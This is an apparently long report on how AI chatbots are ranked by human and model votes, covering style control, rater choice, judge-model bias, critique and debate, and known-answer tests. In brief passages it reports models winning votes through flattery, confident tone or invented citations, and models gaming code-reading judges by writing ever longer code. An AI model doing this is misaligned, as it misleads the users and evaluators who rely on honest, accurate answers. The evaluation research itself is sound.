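### One comparison worked by hand

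Suppose A's answer has 600 tokens, 12 lists, 3 headers and 9 bold passages, and B's has 200 tokens, 4 lists, no headers and 3 bold passages. Arena's researchers published the weights below in 2024. The standard deviations, 0.25 for length and 0.5 for the other features, are invented for the example.

| Feature | Relative difference | z | Weight (γ) | γ × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.5 | 2 | 0.249 | 0.498 |
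| Lists | 0.5 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Headers | 1.0 | 2 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| Bold | 0.5 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Total | | | | 0.596 |

If the two models had equal ratings, the formula would predict that A wins 1 / (1 + e^(−0.596)), or 64%, of such comparisons. The style difference has the same effect as a rating lead of 0.596 × 174, or about 104 points.

Suppose A's model wins 70% of its comparisons with B's, and its answers always differ from B's by this much. Its raw lead is 147 points. Subtracting 104 leaves an adjusted lead of about 44 points, or a win rate of 56%. Length accounts for more than four-fifths of the reduction.

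### Where the method came from

Style control began as a correction for judge models. In the AlpacaEval test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length could easily sway these comparisons. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

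Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of each instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the range of win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%. A developer could try to cheat by shortening a model's answers wherever it does badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to length and raise the model's adjusted win rate, so they added a penalty that discourages large length weights.

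As evidence that the correction worked, they reported that AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But they did not adjust the Arena votes for length. The improvement therefore suggests that the judge model overvalued length compared with people, but it does not show whether people overvalue it too.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) applied the idea to human votes and added the markdown features. A copy of the post on the site of LMSYS, the group that then ran the arena, is titled *Does style matter?* (2024) and lists the resulting changes in rank. The top model stayed first, but GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

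The weights depend heavily on which features the regression includes. When length was left out, the weight for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Li and colleagues warned that length could also correlate with quality. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better.

### A test on 137,293 French votes

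Compar:IA is an arena run by the French government, where users compare anonymous models much as they do on Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 Compar:IA votes, excluding ties, and rated 116 models. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

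| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

If two models are otherwise equal, 19% higher odds give one a win rate of 54%, a lead of about 30 points on Arena's scale. Odds 11% higher give a win rate of 53%, or a lead of about 18 points. These figures can't be compared directly with Arena's weights, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the plain difference between the two answers rather than the relative difference.

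In the fullest version, length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning. Varied vocabulary, measured as the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch, was associated with 16.8% higher odds, a stronger association than either bold or length had. Arena's original four features don't measure vocabulary variety.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The size of the moves depended on the adjustment used. In the research data, controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th, while the full adjustment moved it up 43 places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, switching on style control moved the same model from 47th to first, and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. The live site used different data and its own version of the adjustment, so there is no single adjusted rank for each model.

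GPT-5.3 may look more plausible in first place than in 47th because of what people already believe about the model. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for better evidence in seven capability benchmarks that don't use arena votes. If formatting only distracts voters, removing its influence should bring the arena ranking closer to the rankings from those benchmarks. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings put the models in the same order.

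| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined score) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
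| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Formatting control lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks. None of the differences is reliable, since the 95% interval for each includes zero, although the FrontierMath interval ends at zero. The Epoch comparison also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved furthest on the live site. The result therefore doesn't show that adjustment makes a ranking worse, but anyone who claims the adjusted ranking is closer to models' real ability needs other evidence.

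### What adjustment left in RSI Arena

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a smaller test with much larger differences in length. Ten AI models, working as autonomous agents, each trained the same Nvidia base model into a chatbot. Visitors to a website and a research conference then compared the chatbots blind. NVIDIA Instruct, Nvidia's own chatbot built on the same base, served as a reference.

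The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57% when the two answers were close in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

The ratings used 795 votes. Style control narrowed the spread of the ten chatbots' ratings from 365 points to 208, but the rank correlation between a chatbot's median answer length and its rating fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, which did not change much. With only ten chatbots, such a small fall could easily be due to chance.

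The remaining correlation might mean that the adjustment removed too little, or that the chatbots with longer answers were better. The lowest-rated chatbot, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had a median answer length of 473 characters, and a fifth of its answers were under 150. Many of those were probably too short to be useful. Huang and colleagues concluded that people preferred complete and detailed answers.

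In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to train it. New votes then rated the results. This is circular because votes informed both the training and the evaluation. The DeepSeek-trained chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA Instruct's to 35 below.

Changes in the ten chatbots' ratings had no clear relation to changes in their benchmark scores. A chatbot could also gain rating without writing longer answers. The one trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points relative to NVIDIA Instruct while its answers stayed about the same length.

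The weights differed a good deal between the two stages:

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first stage | RSI Arena, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

With the standard deviations from the worked example, A's longer and more formatted answer would be worth 104 points under Arena's weights, 146 under the first-stage weights and 215 under the second-stage weights. Much of this variation is probably noise. The 95% interval for length in the first stage runs from −0.036 to 0.370, so those votes don't establish that length had a positive weight. An evaluator with a few hundred votes should give an interval for the adjustment as well as for the rating.

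### Why votes can't separate style from quality

Adjusting for length and formatting corrects an error if they sway voters who would otherwise have chosen differently. But they may also make an answer better, in which case the adjustment discards evidence of quality.

A simple model shows why more votes don't settle the matter. Suppose that, for two given models, the log odds that A's answer wins are θq + λz. Here q is how much better the content of A's answer is, z is how much longer the answer is, θ is how strongly voters respond to content, and λ is how strongly they respond to length itself. Nobody records q. If content improves by k on average for each unit of extra length, the regression credits that improvement to length, and its estimate is roughly

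γ ≈ λ + θk

A weight of 0.25 then has several possible explanations:

- **Voters simply like length.** λ is 0.25 and k is 0. The adjustment is right.
- **Voters care only about content.** λ is 0 and θk is 0.25. The adjustment penalises models for having more to say.
- **Voters dislike length but put up with it for the content.** λ is −0.15 and θk is 0.40. The adjustment takes points from long answers when it should add them.

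Collecting more votes makes the estimate of γ more precise, but its two parts stay mixed together.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that models with higher raw ratings use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60, which fits either explanation. Bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 7.4% higher odds when they had chatted for longer. Formatting may matter less once a voter has seen more of each model. But users choose whether to continue, so the difference could also arise because those who do have different questions or received different answers.

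### Experiments that keep the content fixed

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by randomising the presentation. Randomly assigned formatting is uncorrelated with content quality, so k is zero and γ measures only λ. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials, and in 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one on an arena.

To connect such an experiment to accuracy, the evaluator can use known-answer items:

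1. Collect right and wrong answers written by the models under comparison.
2. Make a plain and a formatted version of each. A program can strip out the markdown and leave every word as it was. Changing the length requires a rewrite, so somebody has to check that both versions make the same claims.
3. Show each rater one version, chosen at random.
4. Compare T and F, the shares of right and wrong answers that raters approve, for the plain and the formatted versions.

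Suppose raters approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones in plain text. If formatting raises these rates to 90% and 50%, it makes answers more persuasive whether or not they are right, and doesn't help raters tell the difference. If it raises approval of right answers to 90% and lowers approval of wrong ones to 30%, the clearer layout helps raters find errors, and removing it would make their votes less informative.

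Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a design close to this one in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, but didn't sort answers into right and wrong. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to increase one feature, then rewrite the results to reduce that feature again, so that both versions in a pair had been through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

People chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time.

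The result for length fits the third explanation better than the first. GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which produces padding, and people disliked it. Longer answers that win in an arena may win because they contain more, in which case adjusting for length may remove some real quality. The result for structure goes the other way, because if the content really was the same, layout alone decided most of those votes. Those votes can support a claim about readability, but they shouldn't count towards one about accuracy.

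The evidence is thin for such broad conclusions. With about 90 usable pairs for length, the margin of error is around 10 percentage points. The instructions required people to pay close attention to both content and formatting and to justify each choice, which Arena's visitors don't have to do. In the paper's appendix, the prompt for making structured answers plain again is the same as the prompt for removing flattery, probably because of a copying error, so the actual instruction is unclear.

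### Confidence, flattery and invented evidence

Style control removes only the effects of the features it measures. Suppose two answers are the same length and use no markdown, and one wins because it cites a study that doesn't exist. Every style difference z is zero, so the adjustment is zero and the regression attributes the win to the model's rating. Style control also doesn't adjust for a confident tone, which in Hosking and colleagues' experiment made crowdworkers miss factual errors, or for the fabricated $16 billion figure that persuaded one of Wen and colleagues' raters.

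Adjusting for length can even reward overconfidence. Suppose one model writes 300 tokens, including necessary warnings, and another leaves them out and writes 200. If each wins half the time, their raw ratings are equal. With Arena's 2024 weight and the standard deviation from the worked example, the adjustment puts the model without warnings 35 points ahead.

Evaluators can also adjust for tone. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that people favoured exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, as well as length, bold text and lists. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Arena's method to cover emoji and sentiment. But this adjustment has the same ambiguity, since a positive tone may go with better answers, as Arena acknowledges.

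Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports a study that examined flattery directly. Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, had people in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models and compare them. It analysed 49,383 votes on 51 models and used a judge model to score the conversations.

After controlling for the models' overall strength, one standard deviation more flattery went with 12% higher odds of winning. The same increase in how well an answer achieved the user's goal went with 28% higher odds, while extra length went with 4% lower odds. A control for length would have left the effect of flattery in place, and there was no advantage for longer answers to correct. Longer answers usually won on RSI Arena, and this difference is another reason to estimate the weights from the votes under review rather than borrow them from another site.

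Adjusting for flattery, length and unsupported confidence hardly changed the ranking, and the adjusted version had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. Prolific explains that the models that relied most on flattery were already near the bottom. It also points out that a leaderboard shows only relative positions. If training made every model equally more flattering, the gaps between them would stay the same, and neither the original nor the adjusted ranking would show the change.

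Invented evidence is harder to control for than tone. A judge model can score how flattering an answer is from the text alone, but somebody has to look up a citation to learn whether the source exists and supports the claim. An evaluator who checks the citations in every answer can report how often each model invents evidence, which is more useful than a rating adjusted for it.

### What to publish

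Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The raw win rate measures how often raters preferred a model's answers at their usual length and with their usual formatting, which is how customers will see them. The adjusted rate estimates how often raters would have preferred that model's answers if the two models' answers had matched in length and formatting.

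In the second stage of RSI Arena, NVIDIA Instruct had a raw rating of 1,134, and the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra had 1,041. After adjustment they were nearly level, at 1,054 and 1,061. Someone who saw only the adjusted figures would conclude that an AI agent had matched Nvidia's own training. But when Huang and colleagues ran an extra round of votes, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of its 65 comparisons with that chatbot and lost 18. Huang and colleagues published both sets of ratings, so readers can see that the near-tie depends on the adjustment.

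Huang and colleagues also report that the adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025, so anyone quoting an Arena rank needs to say which version it comes from. Alongside the two win rates, an evaluator should publish:

- the features in the adjustment and the formula for each difference
- the estimated weights, with their intervals
- the typical length and formatting of each model's answers

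The evaluator should also choose the adjustment before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer can try several and report the one that puts its model highest, just as it can with model variants.

If a model still leads after the adjustment, the measured differences in length and formatting probably don't explain its lead, though tone or invented evidence still might. If the lead disappears, the model may have been padding its answers or giving more complete ones. The quickest way to tell is to read a sample of the comparisons it won with the longer answer.

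## Choosing the raters and what they may consult

Reading a sample of comparisons only helps if the reader can recognise the errors in them. A pharmacist may notice that an answer gives a dangerous dose, while most other people would see a clear, well-organised reply. Before collecting votes, an evaluator therefore has to decide who will rate the answers and what they may look up, run or read while rating.

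### What different raters can detect, and what they cost

People judge correctness best when they can see the result. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on 12 AI agents that operate a computer, and found that correctness was the main influence on voters' preferences. Someone who asks an agent to rename a folder can look at the folder afterwards, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together has to go by how the answer reads.

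Paying people to check more carefully is expensive. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent $132,400 recruiting and training annotators for *Social Arena*, who cast 17,676 votes on short role-play replies, or about $7.50 a vote. At that price, the 9.2 million votes behind Arena's text ranking would have cost about $69 million, which explains much of the appeal of volunteers and judge models.

| Raters | What they judge best | What they tend to miss | Cost |
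|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors | Whether an answer suits their own request | Errors in subjects they don't know | Unpaid |
| Paid crowdworkers | Whatever clear instructions tell them to look for | Specialist errors, and errors that take research to find | Several dollars a vote with training |
| Domain experts | Errors within their own field | Errors outside it, or that they have no time to check | Highest, and hardest to recruit |
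| Judge models | Large numbers of answers, against a rubric or reference | Errors they were trained to overlook | Computing time |

### Comparisons in medicine and law

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate the same answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kind of questions patients ask. The laypeople rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them. Among ChatGPT's answers, those the physicians scored as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Among Gemini's, laypeople placed more trust in the answers that physicians considered accurate. Neither pattern is firm with so few raters, but a lay win rate between these models would have reflected little of what the physicians scored.

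Patients can also mark down answers that meet a professional standard. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), answers written by physicians averaged 5.00 for accuracy among experts and 2.50 for trust among patients. The patients' score is more informative because the experts' scores had no spread, which suggests that the physicians' answers served as the reference and the experts did not actually rate them.

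The case for expert raters is clearest when the task is to count errors rather than pick a winner. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. Evaluators at three levels of experience judged both sets of answers.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found factual errors in ChatGPT's answers | Found factual errors in physicians' answers |
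|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The evaluators agreed more about which answers they preferred (0.943) than about whether an answer contained an error (0.486), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The beginner would have produced almost the same win rate as the expert, but the evaluators' estimates of how many of ChatGPT's answers were wrong ranged from a third to more than half.

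In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes how several models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee praised their style and language, but every model scored zero for legal provisions on the written test. Their arguments were inconsistent and often legally unfounded, and some cited statutes that don't exist. A reader without legal training would have seen the good prose but had no way to discover the legal errors.

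Professionals don't always favour professional answers, though. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), a group of ordinary users and licensed therapists rated AI answers above therapists' answers on every measure. The measures concerned supportive communication, which has no answer key, so this may be a real strength of the models. The participants still said they would rather get help from a human therapist.

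### How far a change of raters moves a ranking

Most of these studies are small. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured expert and lay disagreement on a much larger scale, using MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons among six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened domain experts judged each comparison.

Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, so that each pool had a single verdict. The pools disagreed on 23.6% of these, counting cases where only one pool called a tie. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons. In a second dataset, a benchmark's own authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons, so the disagreement isn't limited to crowdworkers.

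Jha calls 9.2% a floor because raters agree most readily on easy comparisons. Other ways of handling split pools give figures from 2.5% to 29.8%. Treating every split as a tie gives the lowest figure because it leaves about the same 265 reversals but divides them by all 10,461 comparisons.

Despite these reversals, the experts' votes and the crowdworkers' votes ranked the six models in exactly the same order. It would be easy to conclude that the choice of raters doesn't matter for rankings. Jha's calculation shows why that would be a mistake:

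1. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.
2. Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their changes is larger than the gap between them and in the right direction. This difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points.
3. The six models' win rates covered a range of 20.1 points. Ten models spread evenly over that range would be about 2.23 points apart.
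4. If the differences follow a normal distribution, any given pair of neighbours then has about a 19.5% chance of swapping.
5. Ten models form nine neighbouring pairs. The chance that none of them swaps is 0.805⁹, or 0.14, so the chance that at least one does is 0.86.

The same method gives 0.28 for six models and 0.9997 for twenty. Luck also helped keep the six-model ranking unchanged, because two of its models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of changing places.

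The calculation is rough because it treats the pairs as independent, although neighbouring pairs share a model, and because part of the 1.9-point shift is sampling noise that more votes would reduce. Moving one place is also a small change. But models on real leaderboards are often much closer together. Jha estimates that two models less than 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping when the raters change. Near the top of Arena's ranking, 4.3 percentage points correspond to roughly 30 rating points, and only 34 rating points separated first place from fifteenth in November 2026. If replacing Arena's visitors with experts had as large an effect as in MultiPref, the order of the top fifteen could change considerably.

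MultiPref has no answer key, so these results don't show which pool was right. The 265 reversals could come from crowdworkers' mistakes, experts' mistakes or differences in taste. An evaluator can find out by giving both pools the same known-answer items and comparing their false positive rates.

### When the crowd is more generous

One rater pool can also be more lenient than another on most measures. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings of 200 text conversations in which one party shares a problem and the other offers support. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 measures. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged the reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding.

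Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. An hour of training didn't bring one group of crowdworkers up to the experts' level, and averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap.

It's less obvious that the experts were the right judges. The people seeking support had rated the replies themselves on nine measures, and on six of these the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were. Support-seekers' ratings are a more direct measure of whether a chatbot makes people feel understood, while expert ratings are a more direct measure of whether it follows good counselling practice. Kumar and colleagues warn that politeness may have inflated the ratings of both crowdworkers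 and support-seekers, which may explain why they agree.

### When experts disagree or miss errors

Hiring experts doesn't produce a single authoritative verdict. In MultiPref, the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. If every comparison had one correct verdict, at least one expert would be wrong whenever they disagreed, so their average error rate would be at least 25%. Many comparisons depend partly on taste, so the real error rate could be lower.

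In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and picked the argument they thought more likely to persuade a judge. One rated Gemini 3 Pro's arguments significantly below those of the other models. The other saw little difference between Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o. If only one graduate had served as the expert rater, Gemini's win rate would have depended on which one was chosen.

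Experts may not even agree with their own earlier judgments. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine language-technology and IT experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as market size and innovativeness. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest had moved by one point. The retest may have been tiny, because the paper doesn't give the number of proposals and all of its percentages are multiples of 12.5%. Predicting the market for a new product is also very different from checking a fact.

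Experts are most likely to miss factual errors when the question falls outside their speciality, when they have too little time, or when finding the error requires looking something up or running something. Wen and colleagues' programming students, for example, approved many wrong programs even though they could run the code. A lawyer who doesn't look up the citations in a fluent argument can miss an invented one, just as a layperson can. Expert panels therefore need known-answer items too. An evaluator should also report each expert's verdicts from before any discussion, since a consensus reached afterwards hides how often the experts disagreed.

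### Judge models as stand-in raters

Judge models are tempting because they cost less than experts. Jha tested three judge models on a sample of MultiPref comparisons, showing them each pair of answers in both orders.

| Judge model | Agreed with crowdworkers | Agreed with experts | Reversed its verdict when the answers changed places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 46.9% | 44.6% |
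| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.9% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.9% | 43.2% | 23.7% |

The agreement figures cover only comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. When Jha included the inconsistent verdicts, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the difference could be due to chance.

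A possible cause, Jha suggests, is that developers often collect the preference data for such models from paid crowdworkers. Nobody has traced the training data of these three, so this is a guess. If it's right, crowdworkers' mistakes could pass into automated grading as follows. A developer trains a model on crowdworkers' choices, and the model learns to favour the same wrong answers. An evaluator then uses the model as a judge. Another developer trains a new chatbot to score well with that judge, and reports the chatbot's win rate according to a second judge with a similar history. The win rate appears free of human bias because no person has voted on the new chatbot, but the crowdworkers' mistakes have influenced both the chatbot's training and its evaluation.

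The usual check on a judge model, which measures how often it agrees with humans, wouldn't reveal this. If those humans are crowdworkers, a judge that has learned their mistakes will score better than one that has learned to avoid them.

Some similar evidence comes from law. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) gave eight models questions about contracts that earlier researchers had given to laypeople and legal professionals. Most of the models' answers were closer to the laypeople's. But these were judgements about contracts, not about the quality of AI answers.

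Judge models don't always lean towards the crowd. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings agreed with the experts' at a median of 0.60, far better than the crowdworkers' did. Gemini had specific questions and worked examples to follow, whereas Jha's judges gave one overall preference, which may explain some of the difference.

A judge can also be much harsher than experts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated 8.8% of answers useful to a practising lawyer, while human experts rated 41.8% useful. It approved only about one in five of the answers that the experts approved, so its T was about 20% if the experts were right. A ranking wouldn't have shown this. When a second automatic grader scored the same 15 models, the two graders' rankings had a correlation of 0.97, though their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.56.

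Judge models did worse than an ordinary trained annotator on social judgement. Wang and colleagues had three experts label each of 152 comparisons as a win for one reply, both good, or both poor. A human annotator matched the experts' label 84% of the time, while four leading judge models matched it 43% to 45% of the time. The annotators had trained on the same guidelines as the experts, which would have helped them.

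AI judges may also favour their own work. Arena (2026) reported in September that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. A developer shouldn't use a judge from the same model family as one of the models being compared, and any evaluator should show the judge each pair of responses in both orders.

It's possible to correct a judge statistically. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that

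judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

where the feature might be an answer's length or how positive it sounds, β is how strongly the judge's score follows the human one, and γ is how much extra credit the judge gives for the feature. With a small set of human ratings, an evaluator can estimate β and γ and work back to the score a person would probably have given. This improved agreement with human ratings for six judge models. But the correction aims at human preferences, mistakes included. If people and the judge overvalue confident answers equally, γ for confidence is zero and the correction leaves the error alone. An evaluator interested in accuracy should fit the correction to verdicts on known-answer items instead.

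### Written criteria and required reasons

Making the existing raters work more carefully is cheaper than bringing in new ones. Wang and colleagues gave Social Arena's annotators detailed rules. For example, a reply based on a plainly wrong reading of a character's feelings had to lose that part of the comparison, whatever its other merits. Annotators judged nine aspects separately and had to explain each choice by pointing to something specific in the replies, so a comment such as "more thorough" wasn't acceptable. Reviewers checked samples of each annotator's work and discarded whole batches when fewer than 75% passed.

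The longer reply won 51.05% of the time, close to chance. On RSI Arena, where visitors followed no such rules, it won 72% of the time.

The rules may not explain this result, because Social Arena's replies contained little padding for anyone to reward. They were only one to three sentences long with no elaborate formatting, and winners were on average just 14 tokens longer than losers. Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group that voted without giving reasons, and no answer key, so the result doesn't show that rules or reasons made the verdicts more accurate. Requiring reasons is weak protection by itself, since most people in Wu's experiment readily justified a choice they hadn't made.

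Good criteria are also hard to write. Lin and colleagues asked their nine experts to describe how they scored proposals, then adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert. Adding an expert's written criteria to basic information about their background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine, by up to 13 percentage points. The experts may have left out much of what they do, or described their standards differently afterwards. The model may also have been too weak to apply the criteria.

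An evaluator can test a set of criteria before relying on it by having half of the raters judge known-answer items with the criteria and half without. The criteria are worth keeping if they increase T − F.

### Sources, critiques and debate

Giving raters material to check answers against has worked better. Sources helped people tell the fictional AI system Theta's right answers from its wrong ones, and an AI fact-checker's search results and quotations made Jain and colleagues' raters more accurate on difficult sentences. Both gains were measured against established answers, but they were modest, and the second had disappeared by a later round.

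An AI-written critique goes further by telling the rater what is wrong with an answer. Whether it helps depends on how often it is right. Let d be the share of wrong answers in which the critic reports an error, a the share of right answers in which it reports an error that isn't there, and w the share of these reports that raters accept. If raters accept true and false reports equally often, and reports are no more common for answers the raters would have rejected anyway, then

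new F = F × (1 − dw)

new T = T × (1 − aw)

Suppose that raters without help approve 80% of right answers (T) and 40% of wrong ones (F), and that they accept 75% of a critic's error reports. A critic that reports errors in 60% of wrong answers lowers F to 22%. If it also reports errors in 20% of right answers, T falls to 68%, and T − F rises from 40 points to 46. If it reports errors in 40% of right answers, T falls to 56% and T − F drops to 34, so the raters tell right from wrong less well than they did without help. They would still approve far fewer wrong answers, so a paper that gave only F would make the critic look successful.

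The formulas assume that raters follow true and false reports equally. Good raters should follow true reports more often, but this isn't guaranteed. Wrong verdicts from Jain and colleagues' fact-checker made raters less accurate. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that an AI model's suggestions also anchored crowdworkers' answers on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task, but left open whether experts would resist better. Raters should therefore record their own verdict before they see a critique, so that the evaluator can count how often the critique changed a right verdict to a wrong one.

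In a debate, two models argue for opposing verdicts and can attack each other's claims, and the rater decides who is right. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. Kenton and colleagues' experiment supports this to some extent, since training with a critic raised peak accuracy slightly and kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer. However, the judge in that experiment was an AI model, and people may respond differently to a skilled argument for the wrong side.

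An evaluator who tries debate with human raters should use questions with known answers and have each model argue for the right answer half the time. If raters do well only when the stronger model has the right answer, they are responding to skill in argument, and debate has not solved the problem of persuasion.

### Agents that operate an application before grading it

A judge can try software instead of reading its code. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Arena, had AI agents click, type and play through applications before grading them. A judge that reads only the code may miss that a game freezes between levels, which a player would quickly discover.

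They tested this on 222 versions of games that AI agents had written for Arena's users. The answer key came mostly from users' complaints. If someone complained that a character fell through platforms, the requirement was that the character could stand on them. An AI model drafted 412 such requirements, 323 labeled broken and 89 labeled working, and people checked them. GPT 5.6 Sol then judged whether each requirement was met, either from the code alone or after also playing the game.

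| | Code only | Code and playing |
|---|---|---|
| Working requirements judged correctly | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Broken requirements judged correctly | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Average of the two | 77.0% | 81.6% |

This improvement is measured against something close to ground truth, and nearly all of it comes from catching more faults. The judge could also answer that it couldn't verify a requirement, so F was at most 37% from the code alone and at most 29% after playing. The overall figures weight the two kinds of requirement equally. On the actual mix, which was mostly broken requirements, accuracy rose from about 69% to 76%.

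The answer key covers only faults that users noticed and mentioned, so a game with a security hole that no player could see would pass. Judges also did much worse when they had to work out for themselves what might be broken, as real evaluators often must.

Chi and colleagues report a separate gain in predicting which of two websites Arena's voters preferred. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 69.1% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, but GPT 5.6 Luna showed no such gain. Accuracy here means agreement with the votes, not correctness.

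A judge that operates the application may also be harder to exploit in training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, reports that models trained against judges that don't operate the application learned to write ever longer code, which raised their scores. This didn't happen with a judge that watched the application in use. Chi and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained a small Qwen model with two reward models, both fitted to human preferences between websites. One scored the code and the other scored recordings of the website in use. The model trained on recording scores wrote 35.7% less code than the one trained on code scores, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, compared with 81.3%.

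They also report that training on recordings raised the model's win rate against its starting version by 6.7 points. The judge for that comparison was an AI model that Arena had calibrated to its own data and leaderboard, so human preferences shaped both the training and the test. The build rate is better evidence, because whether a website builds doesn't depend on what voters think of it.

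## Adding tasks with known answers

A build test is an example of a task with a known answer, because a website either builds or doesn't, however good the code looks. Adding tasks like this to an evaluation gives a measure of correctness that persuasive writing can't raise, as long as the result doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

### What makes a test independent

A test is independent of approval if an answer would get the same verdict however persuasively the model presented it. Four sources of verdicts come close:

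- A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.
- Hidden program tests run a model's code on inputs that the model hasn't seen.
- A measured quantity, such as a program's running time, settles any prediction about it.
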